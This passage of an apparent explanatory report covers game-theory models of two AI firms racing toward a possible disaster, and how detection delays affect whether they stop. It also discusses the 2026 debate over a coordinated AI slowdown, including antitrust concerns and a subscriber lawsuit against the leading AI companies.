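| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, a firm that waited for proof would probably suffer the disaster first. Its best plan is then to stop at the start if a rational rival does the same. Both firms stopping at the start is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both never stopping.

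With a one-year detection delay, a firm does better to wait for proof that the other has stopped than to stop at the start. But if both firms wait, neither stops, so neither gets that proof. Stopping first would break the deadlock, but it is worth only 1.07 to the firm that does it, less than racing on. Both firms therefore race until the disaster in every equilibrium. Faster detection makes the outcome worse because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

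When the delay falls below about seven months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first, because a rational rival will notice and follow soon enough. Even then, if detection is instant and each firm has an 8% chance of being rational, the chance that two firms that are in fact both rational never stop can be as high as 30% under Fudenberg and Koh's formula. If each firm thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being rational, that limit is below 2% even with a one-year delay.

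Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about how capable the teams are can be dangerous. Publishing test scores could intensify a race by showing everyone how close it is, but letting outsiders check whether a company has paused could help end one.

Both models are theoretical, and their percentages depend on numbers chosen for illustration. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm can't resume after stopping, whereas an AI company could restart training within days. They suggest that the threat of restarting could make both firms stop earlier, but could also keep a race going beyond the upper limit.

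### Whether an agreed slowdown would protect the leaders

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI companies to slow down together. He warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

Critics suspected that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported the concern that a slowdown could consolidate the leaders' power while many other companies were trying to catch up.

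The adoption models give this suspicion some support. Two firms kept a combined 17 when they could commit to adoption dates, compared with 8 when each had to guard against preemption. An agreement to slow down could save AI companies money in the same way, whether or not safety was the motive, and customers would wait longer for better models.

Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots made a similar argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They allege that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Much of their case rests on the public statements of support made on 12 September, which are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed plan would be.

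The companies had not commented on the suit by the next day, but two of them had already taken positions on competition law. Amodei had written that the government should mediate safety talks between companies, or at least allow them by granting a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said the work need not wait for an exemption or new legislation.

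Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without one.

The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, or ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a visible and credible pause by the leader could be enough if the danger is already so high that a rival would stop once it saw the leader stop. Below that level, the rival would keep going and take the leader's business, so a company that wanted to slow down would need an agreement or a rule that bound its rivals too.

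A slowdown could also let followers catch up, which counters the claim that it would protect the leaders. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) puts open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind. If the leaders halved their pace and a follower six months behind did not, the follower would catch up in a year. It might take longer if the follower had relied on copying the leaders' newest models.

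If a slowdown covers only the largest companies, followers can catch up, but they can also continue the dangerous research, so the safety gain may be short-lived. A slowdown that covers every developer would reduce the risk for longer but would also tend to keep today's leaders ahead.
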